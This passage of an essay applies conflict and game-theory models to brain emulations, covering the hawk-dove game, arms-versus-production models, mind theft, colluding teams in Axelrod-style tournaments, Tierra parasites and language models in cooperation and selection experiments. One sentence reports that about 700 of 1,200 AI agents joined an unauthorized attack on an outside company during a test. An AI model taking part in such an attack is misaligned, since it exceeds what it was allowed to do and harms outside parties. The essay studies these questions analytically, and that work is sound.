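The opposite rule, in which owners give way to intruders, is stable under the same condition but rare in nature at best. A newcomer who takes a territory becomes its owner and must hand it to the next arrival. If the same two individuals keep meeting, they swap places repeatedly and lose something with each move. When further meetings are likely enough and fights harmful enough, respect for owners can become the only stable convention. Clans that deal with each other for centuries would meet these conditions more easily than passing strangers.

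Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a flaw in treating V and C as fixed. Where everyone respects ownership, winning a territory is worth more because the winner will keep it. Losing a fight also does less harm to an animal without a territory, because its prospects were poor anyway. In the case Grafen considers, territories last, only owners breed, and vacant territories are rare. Animals without territories then have nothing to gain from peace, so they fight even when the owner is stronger. He calls this the desperado effect.

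An emulation who can't pay tonight's rent is in much the same position. She needs hardware to run, all of it belongs to somebody, and a threat to delete her does little to deter her if she is about to end anyway. However, most emulations would rent hardware with their wages, so they could survive without owning any. A short-lived copy who is content to end has no reason to become a desperado either.

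*The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* describes a version of hawk–dove in which players carry their wealth from one contest to the next, and doves do better below a certain level of wealth. The two results differ because these poor players can survive by sharing prizes, while Grafen's landless animals get nothing unless they fight. A society of emulations could give its losers something to protect. For instance, retirement at a thousandth of human speed would cost only about a thousandth as much as life at human speed. Evicted workers would have a reason to leave quietly if fighting meant losing that retirement.

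Inequality may also undermine respect for property. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) examines a strategy of leaving other people's possessions alone but retaliating against theft. This strategy is stable when two equally strong parties have fairly similar holdings, but not when one has far more. Hanson expects a thousand clans to earn most wages, which would leave the rest with little.

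The animal evidence for ownership conventions is weaker than it once seemed. In a field experiment, a researcher netted male speckled wood butterflies that held patches of sunlight and released them after other males had moved in. The new owners always won against the returning males. But *Game theory in biology* reports that later work did not confirm this. When an owner left for a while and another male took his patch, the original owner typically fought and won it back. Grafen had already suspected that owners win mainly because they are good fighters.

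### Dividing effort between work and weapons

The hawk–dove game assumes the prize already exists. Economists wanted to know how much people produce when others might seize their output. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) credit Haavelmo (1954) with the first model of this choice. Other economists mostly ignored the subject until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up decades later.

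In the basic model, two parties have one unit of resources each. They spend amounts G1 and G2 on arms and use the rest to produce goods. All the goods go into a common pool, which they divide by force:

share of party 1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive force is. If one side has twice the arms of the other, it gets two thirds of the pool when m is 1 and eight ninths when m is 3. The share can also represent the chance of winning the whole pool, in which case a higher m means that luck matters less.

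Party 1 receives its share of the pool, which contains 2 − G1 − G2. Suppose that both parties have chosen the same amount G, and party 1 considers buying slightly more. Per unit of extra arms, its share rises by m/(4G). Since the pool contains 2(1 − G), it gains m(1 − G)/(2G). But each unit spent on arms also removes a unit from the pool, half of which party 1 would have received. It stops buying when the gain equals the loss:

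m(1 − G)/(2G) = 1/2

which gives G = m/(1 + m). At m = 1, both sides spend half their resources on arms. At m = 3, they spend three quarters. Neither gains an advantage, since their arms cancel out, and each ends up with 1/(1 + m) instead of the full unit it could have had.

Both sides may avoid war and divide the goods by negotiation. They still need arms, because a side that disarmed would get nothing.

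In this model, the poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on arms. If m is 1 and one party has 1.4 units while the other has 0.6, both spend 0.5 on arms, which is about a third of the first party's resources and five sixths of the second's. They then split the pool equally. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poor party gives up little by arming because it has little to produce with, and it can win a share of what the rich party makes.

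Greater productivity is a handicap for the same reason. Suppose that Ruth makes four goods from each unit of resources and Tom makes one. Ruth gives up more goods for each unit she puts into arms, so she arms half as much as Tom and ends up with a third of the pool, or 0.83 goods to Tom's 1.67. If theirs were the only two lineages, Tom's would outgrow Ruth's despite being less productive.

The result can reverse in a large population where pairs form at random, because two people like Ruth get 2 each, while two people like Tom get 0.5 each.

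| | Partner like Ruth | Partner like Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| Tom | 1.67 | 0.50 |

Ruth does better with any partner than Tom would have done in her place, so her type spreads even though she loses to every Tom she meets. The danger to productive people therefore seems greatest when a few clans confront each other, because a clan's growth relative to one rival then matters most.

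Merging into large groups reduces the waste. If n equal parties fight over everything they jointly produce, the same calculation has them spending a fraction m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)) of their resources on arms. At m = 1, that is 90% for ten parties and 50% for two. A single group would spend nothing if its members didn't fight among themselves. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that stable groups generally make conflict less severe, but that quarrels inside a group can outweigh the gains from further merging. Copies who trust each other might quarrel less, which would give clans an economic reason to grow even if they don't want to conquer anyone.

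### How much law helps

Now suppose that law secures a fraction t of each party's own goods, and only the remainder goes into the contested pool. A party that buys arms now loses production it would certainly have kept. At m = 1, the gain from a little more arms is (1 − t)(1 − G)/(2G), and the loss is t + (1 − t)/2. Setting them equal gives

G = (1 − t)/2

With no law, each side still spends half its resources on arms. When t is 0.9, it spends 5%.

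| Fraction secured by law | Spent on arms, m = 1 | Spent on arms, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 1% |

Better law can make up for more decisive weapons. If m doubles from 1 to 2, raising t from 0.9 to about 0.95 brings arms spending back to 5%. The table stops at m = 2 because the calculation stops working at much higher values of m when t is high. One side would then do better to disarm completely and live on what the law protects. The other would then cut its own spending, and neither would settle on a fixed amount.

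The model also implies that, under fairly good law, selection would favor lineages that put nearly all their effort into production and a little into protecting what they produce. Take t = 0.9 and m = 1, where ordinary lineages put 5% into arms and end up with 0.95. A lineage of raiders that puts 30% into arms wins 86% of the contested goods, but it produces so much less that it ends up with only 0.77, while its victims get 0.88. A lineage that puts nothing into arms gets 0.90, about 5% less than its neighbors, which would be a serious handicap if it compounded every week.

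This example unrealistically assumes that the law costs nothing to enforce. But the law raises each party's income from 0.50 to 0.95, so both would gain even if policing took 40% of what they could produce. The model also leaves out the risk that the police will steal.

### When anarchy breaks down

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks how long people can go on seizing and defending resources without a higher authority. His examples of anarchy include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. He argues that anarchy can be orderly but is fragile. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays high enough to survive on. Otherwise it may dissolve into formless disorder or give way to a hierarchy.

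Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the threshold in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness (m) of one. To see why, suppose that two clans fight over territory round after round, that both always devote the same fraction of what they hold to arms, and that one starts with 10% more. When m is 0.5, its lead shrinks to about 5% after one round and keeps shrinking. When m is 2, the lead grows to 21%, then 46%, and after five rounds the clan has about 21 times as much territory as its rival. The earlier arms calculation gave a steady balance even at m = 3 because each party's resources were safe and only its goods were at risk.

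Subsistence wages leave little to spend on arms. If an emulation earns 10% more than her hardware costs, she can spend at most 9% of her income on arms and still afford to run. In the model with m = 1, law would have to secure about 82% of her output to bring arms spending that low. An emulation who earned four times her hardware costs could survive without law, though she would spend half her income on arms.

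The survival condition is less of a threat to a clan. A clan that can't afford both guards and a thousand workers can run fewer workers, or cheaply store most of its members as files. Spending on arms would then reduce the number of running emulations without necessarily leaving the rest with too little to survive. Hirshleifer's first condition, that force not be too decisive, is harder for a clan to get around.

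Hausken reached the opposite conclusion from Hirshleifer by dropping the assumption that each group acts as one. In his model, members would rather let others do the fighting, so production and fighting can coexist even when force is very decisive and survival requires a high income, though the balance becomes easier to upset as force becomes more decisive. If he is right, selfishness inside human groups has helped to limit wars between them. Loyal copies might lack this restraint, because the better a clan's members cooperate, the more closely the clan would resemble the unified contestants in Hirshleifer's model.

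Traders who expect to meet again have more reason to treat each other well, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that concern for the future can also lead two armed parties to fight. Keeping the peace requires new arms every year, whereas victory can change their positions permanently. Suppose that two clans could produce 50 a year each, but each spends 15 on arms and keeps 35. A war would destroy one year's output, after which the winner would own everything and need no arms. With an even chance of winning 100 a year, each clan can expect an average of 50 a year after the war. Each loses 35 in the first year and gains an average of 15 in every later year, so on average it recovers the loss in less than three years after the war. A lineage that is wary of risking everything it owns should still avoid this gamble, unless it has an archive that its rival can't reach.

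### Two stable outcomes

In some models, the same people under the same laws could end up as either producers or predators. *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) analyzes rent-seeking, defined as any activity that uses up resources to redistribute wealth, including theft, lawsuits and corruption. A machine-written summary with the same title on progress.org (2026) reports three reasons why predation can become more attractive as it spreads: the first predators pay setup costs that later ones avoid, attacks create a demand for defense, and each predator is safer when there are many others.

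An invented example along the lines of their farm economy shows how this can trap people. A producer makes 10 by selling goods on the market, or 4 by growing food that no thief can touch. A thief can take at most 7. When there are no thieves, production pays more than theft, so a few newcomers who try stealing give it up. But every thief lowers what producers keep, and once more than 30% of people steal, theft pays better and more people take it up. Nobody will produce for the market if she keeps less than 4, so thieves eventually have to share a limited amount, and each takes less as their number grows. People stop switching to theft when 60% are thieves and everybody gets 4.

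A small improvement in policing won't help at that point. If police reduce the most a thief can take from 7 to 6, nothing changes, because there are so many thieves that each gets only 4 anyway. The limit has to fall below 4 before theft stops being worthwhile. In the progress.org summary, Murphy and his coauthors say that the bad outcome "will not be affected by minor improvements of property rights".

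These models explain why a rare predator might fail. In the compound-growth arithmetic of the first section, a variant had the same advantage however common it was. Here, a thief is at a disadvantage until theft is widespread, so a lawful society could absorb many small outbreaks of theft but might not survive a large, sudden one. If a clan of thieves copied itself from 1% to 35% of the population before anyone reacted, it would push the society past the threshold in the example, and other people would start stealing too.

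History plays a similar role in Acemoglu's *Reward structures and the allocation of talent*, where the current rewards for production and rent-seeking depend on earlier generations' choices and on expectations about the future. The first emulations would presumably live under human courts and property law, which is a good start if the law covers them. If it treats them as stolen goods or as nobody's responsibility, many could start out among predators.

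There may also be no good outcome to preserve. If a thief could take 12 when a producer makes only 10, theft would yield more than production from the start. *Predatory equilibria* (Wittenberg, 2022) likewise finds many of the worst results when predation is very successful and the players are fairly evenly matched, and in some cases the economy may collapse. Copies of similar ability would be evenly matched, so the outcome would depend heavily on how profitable theft could be.

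Predators can also use the law itself. Murphy and his coauthors argue that corrupt officials do the most damage to innovators, who need more permits than established firms and have less money for bribes. If emulations needed a license for every new copy, officials could demand a bribe each time a clan grew. An established clan might also bribe them to refuse licenses to its rivals.

### The theft of minds

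Stealing a mind differs from stealing goods because the thief can copy the mind and leave the original in place, then make as many more copies as he can run. The conflict models assume that whatever one side gains, the other loses, so they describe the theft of computers better than the theft of minds.

Hanson expects emulations to fear exposed secrets and lost investments, as well as torture and slavery. In 1994 he suggested they might prefer physical bodies whose skulls self-destruct when someone breaks in, and might be wary of traveling as data without strong encryption. He also expects mind theft to arouse great moral outrage, which could make witnesses more willing to report it.

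Low wages reduce the profit from piracy, as they do from slavery, but stealing a trained specialist can still be profitable. Suppose a computer rents for 100 a year and hiding it from inspectors adds 30. An ordinary worker brings in 110, so a pirate loses 20 a year on each stolen copy. A specialist might bring in 400, which would earn the pirate 270 a year per copy. If he can run a thousand copies, one theft is worth 270,000 a year, at least until the extra supply lowers the price of the specialist's work.

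The pirate also needs a place to run the stolen copies. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an emulation city, so a large hidden computer might be easy to find by its heat and power use. A few hundred stolen copies would be much harder to detect. Hanson also expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them. This competition could reduce the pirate's profit further, since a stolen lawyer would be worth less if people could run another lawyer for free.

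Copying multiplies the opportunities for theft. Suppose a clan runs a million short-lived copies a day, and each has a one in 100 million chance of being stolen. The clan then has a 1% chance of losing a copy each day and about a 97% chance over a year. It might respond by sending out fewer copies, running them only in sealed machines, or removing secrets from their memories if technicians learned how. These measures would all raise the cost of using the clan's best workers.

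Piracy would also discourage training. Suppose a clan can recover the cost of training a surgeon in one year if it sells all her labor itself. If pirates take half its customers, recovery takes two years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, her skills might be obsolete by then, so the clan might not train her at all. Honest people would then lose the output she would have produced, and no thief would gain it.

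### What copying would do to law and force

Economists can say what follows from given values of t and m, but nobody knows what those values would be for emulations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of m even for human conflicts.

There are decent reasons to expect cheap policing to raise t. Hanson suggests that surveillance, secure operating systems and tiny identity tags could protect property better than current methods do. Strong encryption already protects data from thieves who own far more computers than their victims. But an emulation must be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the machine running her could read her. It is a guess that security would improve faster than methods of theft.

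More information may also help thieves. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models a passerby who can take an owner's property or leave it alone. The owner can yield or fight, and a fight hurts both. If the passerby can learn, at a small loss to himself, what the owner did last time, respect for property evolves from most starting points. If he can learn exactly how often she fights, that respect doesn't last. Owners then fight just often enough to make theft unprofitable, which is half the time if a thief loses as much in a fight as he gains when the owner yields. Once owners all behave alike, nobody bothers to check their reputations, so owners have no reason to maintain them and eventually stop resisting, and everybody steals.

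This result concerns owners who must defend themselves. Police who identify thieves after a crime use a different kind of information, and their work should still raise t.

Cheaper soldiers don't by themselves change m, because if both sides can afford ten times as many, the ratio between them stays the same. Hanson says that soldiers with backups are just another form of cheaper labor, and are little evidence of whether attack is easier than defense. They could raise m, making force more decisive, if the side with a small lead could copy a victorious army before its rival recovered. That is a guess, and it depends as much on how fast factories can produce as on how brave the soldiers are.

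Stolen copies might have a stronger effect. A clan that stole a copy of a rival's chief of security could test thousands of attacks on copies of her and keep the one that worked. The outcome would then depend less on luck, which is what a higher m means. This is a guess, though a plausible one if the defender can't change her plans after the theft.

Defenders could have an advantage that arms spending doesn't capture. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest, which Grossman and Kim used to separate attack from defense, in which equally armed sides can have different chances of winning. Suppose a defender wins 90% of the time against an attacker with the same arms. The attacker then needs nine times the defender's arms for an even chance if m, the decisiveness of weapons, is 1, but only three times as many if m is 2. More decisive weapons would therefore make even a strong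 defensive advantage easier to overcome.

Sudden technical leads are perhaps the most serious danger, because they could matter even if m stayed low. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a clan three months ahead of its rival has only about 1% more to spend on arms. If the economy doubles every month, the clan has eight times as much to spend, and at m = 1 it wins eight ninths of what they fight over. This assumes that the lead applies to weapons and that the rival can't copy them in time. A clan that far ahead might also be able to ignore the courts, so property protection could fail when its rivals most needed it.

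## Experiments with competing programs

A computer tournament can include strategies its organizer didn't think of, because the entrants write them, whereas an economist who builds a model writes every strategy in it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments around 1980. Each entrant wrote a program to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Press and Dyson later used. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both refused. If only one refused, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Every program played every other program, and the highest total score won.

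The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit-for-tat won both, as *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) recounts.

Axelrod then ran a simulation in which higher-scoring programs left more copies in the next generation, so the mix of opponents changed over time. Tit-for-tat again did best. A program that had finished eighth in the second tournament by exploiting weaker entries gained ground for about 200 generations, until those entries had nearly disappeared, but it was extinct by the thousandth generation.

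This supports Hanson's forecast, but the result depends on which other programs are playing. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) enters the original programs and newer ones in a contest of 272 programs, and the best of the originals comes only 16th. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compares winners across many tournaments. The winners cooperated less than 35% of the time in noisy tournaments, where moves sometimes go wrong, and less than 10% of the time in tournaments where a match could end after any round.

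### A team that served its leader

Axelrod allowed each entrant one program. In July 2004 and April 2005, other researchers recreated his tournaments to mark the twentieth anniversary of his book and invited people to enter several programs each. That let entrants test the parochial strategy.

A team from the University of Southampton won. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team's programs worked. Each program began every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Two ordinary members that recognized each other cooperated for the rest of the match. An ordinary member that recognized its team's leader kept cooperating, although the leader never cooperated in return. Ordinary members did not cooperate with any other program.

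In a match of 200 rounds, a leader could therefore collect almost 1,000 points from a member, which got almost nothing. Two ordinary cooperators would have earned 600 each. An outsider that met an ordinary member could earn little more than 200, so the members helped their leader both by giving it points and by keeping its rivals' scores low. The winning leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

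Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, or 112 in all. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a rival team's account of the contest and count 223 entries, so slightly more than half were Southampton's. In the league without noise, these were the top five:

| Place | Entrant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | Southampton | 110,611 |
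| 3 | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim, a standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | Slany and Kienreich's version of tit-for-tat | 100,604 |

The winner beat Grim, which never cooperates again once its opponent refuses to, by 16%. Rogers and colleagues report that their winner finished 13% ahead of the best outside program, a figure that may differ because they are describing the noisy league.

In a comment under *Iterated PD* (2004) on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin objected that the team had won only because the tournament rewarded the top scorer. The team's average score was apparently low, and its leaders placed high because other members sacrificed their own scores. Among copying minds, selection acts on a clan's total holdings, so a clan that enriches one member by impoverishing the rest may not grow.

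### What happens when winners multiply

Rogers and colleagues later ran experiments that partly answer Quiggin. They put a leader and one to four ordinary members among 18 standard programs, and each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. In another version, they drew random pairs of programs after each tournament, copied the higher scorer of each pair into the next generation, and repeated this until one program had taken over.

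| Team size | Team's average score per round | Best outsider's score | Ordinary tournaments the team won | Takeovers by the team when winners multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.35 | 48% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 86% | 77% |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 92% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.22 | 96% | 94% |

A team of three made up only a seventh of the players, but its average score was slightly higher than the best outsider's. Even the members who let their leader exploit them did well, because the noise hurt everyone else more. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental refusal sets off a long series of retaliations. Team members who have recognized each other ignore accidents and keep cooperating.

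The advantage is smaller without noise. The 18 standard programs can then cooperate with each other through reciprocity, and team members who sacrifice themselves for a leader generally score badly. Rogers and colleagues report that other researchers found the multiplying format moderately effective against teams in noise-free games.

The noisy game probably exaggerates how fragile fair dealing between strangers would be, because the programs could communicate only through their moves. Emulations would sometimes misunderstand each other, but they could also apologize, explain a late payment or ask a court to settle a dispute. The standard programs are also weak opponents, since they include one that moves at random and one that always cooperates. The experiment shows that a parochial strategy can spread from a small start against opponents like these, but not that it would beat well-organized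 strangers.

The fighting would stop whether leaders or ordinary team members took over, because both cooperate with copies of themselves. A world that one clan had conquered might be very peaceful, but the score tables don't measure whether anyone would be glad of it.

### Who may enter, and how often

The 2004 result depended heavily on the rules of entry. The organizers set no limit on the number of programs. But when Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 copies of a program that would sacrifice itself for a leader they called the Emperor, the organizers accepted only one. Slany and Kienreich calculate that 100 extra helpers would have given their best program 196,291 points, 43% more than Southampton's.

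In 2005 the organizers allowed each institution 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. In the noise-free league, leaders from different teams took three of the top four places. Slany and Kienreich's Godfather won that league with the help of 20 "hitmen". Southampton won the noisy league again, but its lead over the best outside program shrank to 5%.

For emulations, the closest thing to an entry rule is a law or a price that limits copying. Tournament entrants could add copies for free, but an emulated helper would need hardware, and one who earned almost nothing would soon be unable to pay for it unless the leader shared his winnings. In the noisy experiment, the ordinary members could probably have supported themselves, since they outscored all but one outsider in a team of three and every outsider in larger teams. But a clan would have trouble keeping many helpers who earned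 less than they cost, whereas Slany and Kienreich could have kept 10,000 of them in the tournament for free.

Limits on copying only work if officials can tell which competitors belong to the same group. Slany and Kienreich got a second group of programs into the 2004 contest under the name of an invented entrant, Constantin Ionescu, and had more invented people ready. In 2005 they suspected that some of the lowest-scoring programs in a league for individual entries were secretly helping the winner. The same programs also seemed to help Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which the two knew to be innocent, and they eventually decided that their suspicion was most likely wrong. They argue that no method can decide for every set of programs whether its members are colluding. A method could still catch many cases, and a registry of brain scans would show which emulations were copies of the same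 person, though not which ones were cheating together.

Recognition is also a problem for the team. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that both players complete a password of L moves without an error is

0.9^(2L)

With a seven-move password, the chance of mutual recognition is only about 23%. A shorter password fails less often, but strangers are more likely to play it by accident. Borrowing from radio and telephone engineering, the Southampton researchers used a 15-move sequence from which a player could recover the password despite up to three errors. This raised the chance of mutual recognition to 89%. The programs also guarded against impostors by ending cooperation with any supposed teammate that behaved wrongly. Copied people would recognize each other much more easily because they could talk.

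### Programs that copy themselves

The tournament organizers did all the copying, but in Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs copied themselves. According to *TIERRA*, a Stanford summary, Ray had learned about self-copying code from the game Core War, in which players write programs that try to crash each other in shared memory. Ray added random copying errors and let the programs evolve.

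Ray also made destruction harder by letting a Tierran program write only in its own block of memory, so it could not erase a neighbor. It could still read and run the neighbor's code. He began with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room, usually starting with the oldest.

Shorter programs soon appeared, because they took less time to copy. Some, about 45 instructions long, had lost the ancestor's copying code and reproduced by running a neighbor's instead. These parasites couldn't survive alone, so their numbers fell when they became too common and their hosts too rare.

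The parasites harmed their hosts indirectly, because their offspring took up memory that the hosts' offspring could have used. Messenger, a magazine of the University of Delaware, where Ray worked, reported that the parasites caused their hosts no harm, but that is true only of the act itself, since a host could go on copying while a parasite used its code. A clan that secretly ran stolen copies of a rival's best lawyer would also harm the rival indirectly, by taking customers the rival could have had.

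The hosts then evolved resistance, and some became what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite began to run a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processing time and used it to copy itself. The hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites and became nearly uniform. Programs then appeared in this population that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control from one neighbor to the next. Later, cheats appeared among these cooperators and seized control as it passed.

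Ray (1995) emphasizes that all of this developed from one ancestor that contained only instructions for copying. The order of events fits the theory of kin cooperation from the game-theory section, since cooperation appeared once most neighbors were close relatives, and cheats invaded when it was well established. The same history also shows why predators may not stay dominant. The parasites lost to programs that preyed on them, much as Axelrod's exploiter lost when it ran out of victims.

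Tierra is weak evidence about how often minds would become predators. Its programs became parasites through random copying errors, and a program that lost a section had an immediate advantage because it was shorter. A copied person who lost half of her brain would not gain a similar advantage. People can also foresee theft and guard against it, but they can plan it too, which Tierra's programs couldn't.

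The smallest Tierran program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to Messenger. This resembles Bostrom's fear that selection will strip away traits that don't help a mind multiply, but the ancestor had no such traits to lose. Evolution only replaced its clumsy way of copying itself with a shorter one. Selection didn't always favor small programs, since some had more than 23,000 instructions, although the large ones soon died out.

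### What protected memory would change

Tierra's parasites depended on a single design decision: letting programs run each other's code. In Avida, a later system, each program has its own protected memory and can't read or run another program's code, so Tierra's kind of parasite can't arise unless the experimenter gives programs a way into each other's memory. Avida's programs compete by copying themselves faster and by performing tasks that the experimenter rewards with extra processing time.

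This is the clearest experimental support for Hanson's emphasis on property rights. The same process of copying, error and selection produces thieves when code is open to all, and something more like rival workers when code is protected. Protection in Avida is perfect and requires no resources because it is part of the simulated world's physics. Emulations would have to pay engineers and police for protection, and engineers and police make mistakes and take bribes.

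Protection also fails when a program's job is to copy others. Researchers have built models of early life in which each program copies any program that attaches to it. They regard parasites as practically inevitable in such systems, because a program can be copied by others without doing the work of copying them. Some emulations would have similar jobs. A company that stores and launches copies for many clans must be able to read their files, and a clan that took control of the company could launch its own members at the other clans' expense.

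### Language models in Axelrod's game

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble emulations a little more than Tierra's programs do. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it exactly, and the model can give reasons for cooperating or refusing. But developers create it by training it on text, not by scanning a brain, and then adjust its habits to suit their customers, so its kindness or ruthlessness in a game may be the developer's choice.

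Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into tournaments like Axelrod's. Their main populations contained 24 players, with two copies each of ten standard programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The models received the rules, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximize their total score. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with above-average scores gained copies.

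With Axelrod's payoffs, the threat of permanent refusal can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half, compared with one third in the earlier donation game. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried chances on both sides of that line. These are the results for the more advanced models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini:

| Chance of another round | How often Gemini cooperated | How often OpenAI's model cooperated | Gemini copies in phase 5 | OpenAI copies in phase 5 |
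|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when another round became unlikely, while OpenAI's model cooperated even more and was extinct by the third phase. The only other survivor besides Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that begins by refusing to cooperate, which had eight copies. These ruthless players took over the population, but they almost never cooperate with one another, so by the end each would have earned about 1 point per round, about a third of what cooperators could have earned.

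This result is striking for short-lived copies, who may deal with any one stranger for only a single round. In the tournament, however, every match started with a clean record, whereas a customer cheated by a copy can still boycott the copy's clan, even if it ends an hour later.

The results with longer matches are harder to interpret. When the chance of another round was 75%, the population of advanced models and standard programs didn't change, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call this level an equilibrium "sweet spot". But they rounded the number of copies to whole players after each phase, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. A strategy with a 5% advantage would take over a large population by the first section's arithmetic, but here it would have stayed at two copies however many phases they ran. They also ran each tournament only once, so the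 difference between two copies and three may be luck.

Another tournament pitted four copies each of Gemini, OpenAI's model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku against a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and one that moves at random. After each round, a match had a 90% chance of continuing. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini and the guessing program each grew from four copies to six, Claude grew to five, and OpenAI's model fell to three. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time right after another player had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. Gemini's caution seems to have helped it slightly, but it was generally cooperative here, though it had been ruthless in short matches. If copied people are equally flexible, the length of their dealings may matter more than whether the original person was kind.

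A model's behavior also differs from the behavior that selection would favor. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the two as payoffs grow. In a standard evolutionary calculation, larger payoffs strengthen selection and defection takes over. The five language models, taken together, became more cooperative instead, but nobody had selected them for their scores in the game. A survey of how people treat each other when stakes are high might similarly mislead us about copied minds, because it would describe the population before selection began.

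### Models that think they face themselves

The case for loyalty among copies assumes that a copy will treat another copy better than it treats a stranger. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models do this. In each of 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. In two-player games, the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. Each contributed point therefore returns only 0.8 points to each player, so a player gets more by keeping it. But two copies that were sure to choose alike should contribute everything, since each would then get 16 points per round instead of 10.

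In the first two experiments, the researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself, though its opponent was actually a model from another developer. In the first experiment, three of the four models generally contributed less when told they were playing themselves if their instructions stressed the common good, but more if the instructions stressed their own payoff. The difference reached about 4 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, the pattern mostly disappeared, and two models usually contributed less when told they were playing themselves.

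In the third experiment, each model actually played in groups of four. When its instructions stressed the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew that the other players were copies of itself. Llama 4 also gave its copies more under that instruction, but it gave them less when told to be selfish. GPT-4o showed no clear difference. Only seven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

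Being copies therefore doesn't reliably make language models loyal to each other. But evolution has given people strong feelings about their relatives, and nothing similar has shaped these models. An emulation would also remember being the same person as her copy, whereas the models had only a name in their instructions. The experiment is better evidence against the idea that any intelligent copies will reason their way to cooperation. Some models remarked that the players had similar reasoning abilities, but didn't consistently contribute more as a result.

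Copies can also act together without being selected for it. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorized attack on an outside company during a test. Even if all the agents ran the same model, the incident didn't test selection, because nobody measured whether the agents that attacked gained more copies than those that didn't.

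### Selection among language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an early selection experiment with language models by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Models repeatedly decided how much to donate to each other. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and gave advice to newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably among copies of Google's Gemini 1.5.

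The design leaves it unclear how much of the rise in cooperation came from selection. If Claude tends to write more cooperative strategies whenever somebody asks it for a new one, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random.

Pilgrim and colleagues included such a lottery in their experiment. They created markets of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for answering an arithmetic problem. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. In the lottery version, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

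| Market | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Lottery | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents never learned how the market paid them, had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't plan to cut corners. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less took longer to go bankrupt and also worked less carefully. The lottery suggests that rewriting the instructions tends to improve accuracy by itself, though the improvement was not statistically significant. If so, selection in the second market overcame a drift toward higher accuracy.

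For emulations, hardware costs resemble the charge for tokens. Every copy must pay them, but a copy is penalized for careless or dishonest work only if somebody notices. A market with poor inspection could therefore fill with bad workers even if none of them meant any harm. The other market had a more encouraging result. Its fine made answering worthwhile only for agents who were right at least 80% of the time, and careful work spread within 25 rounds.

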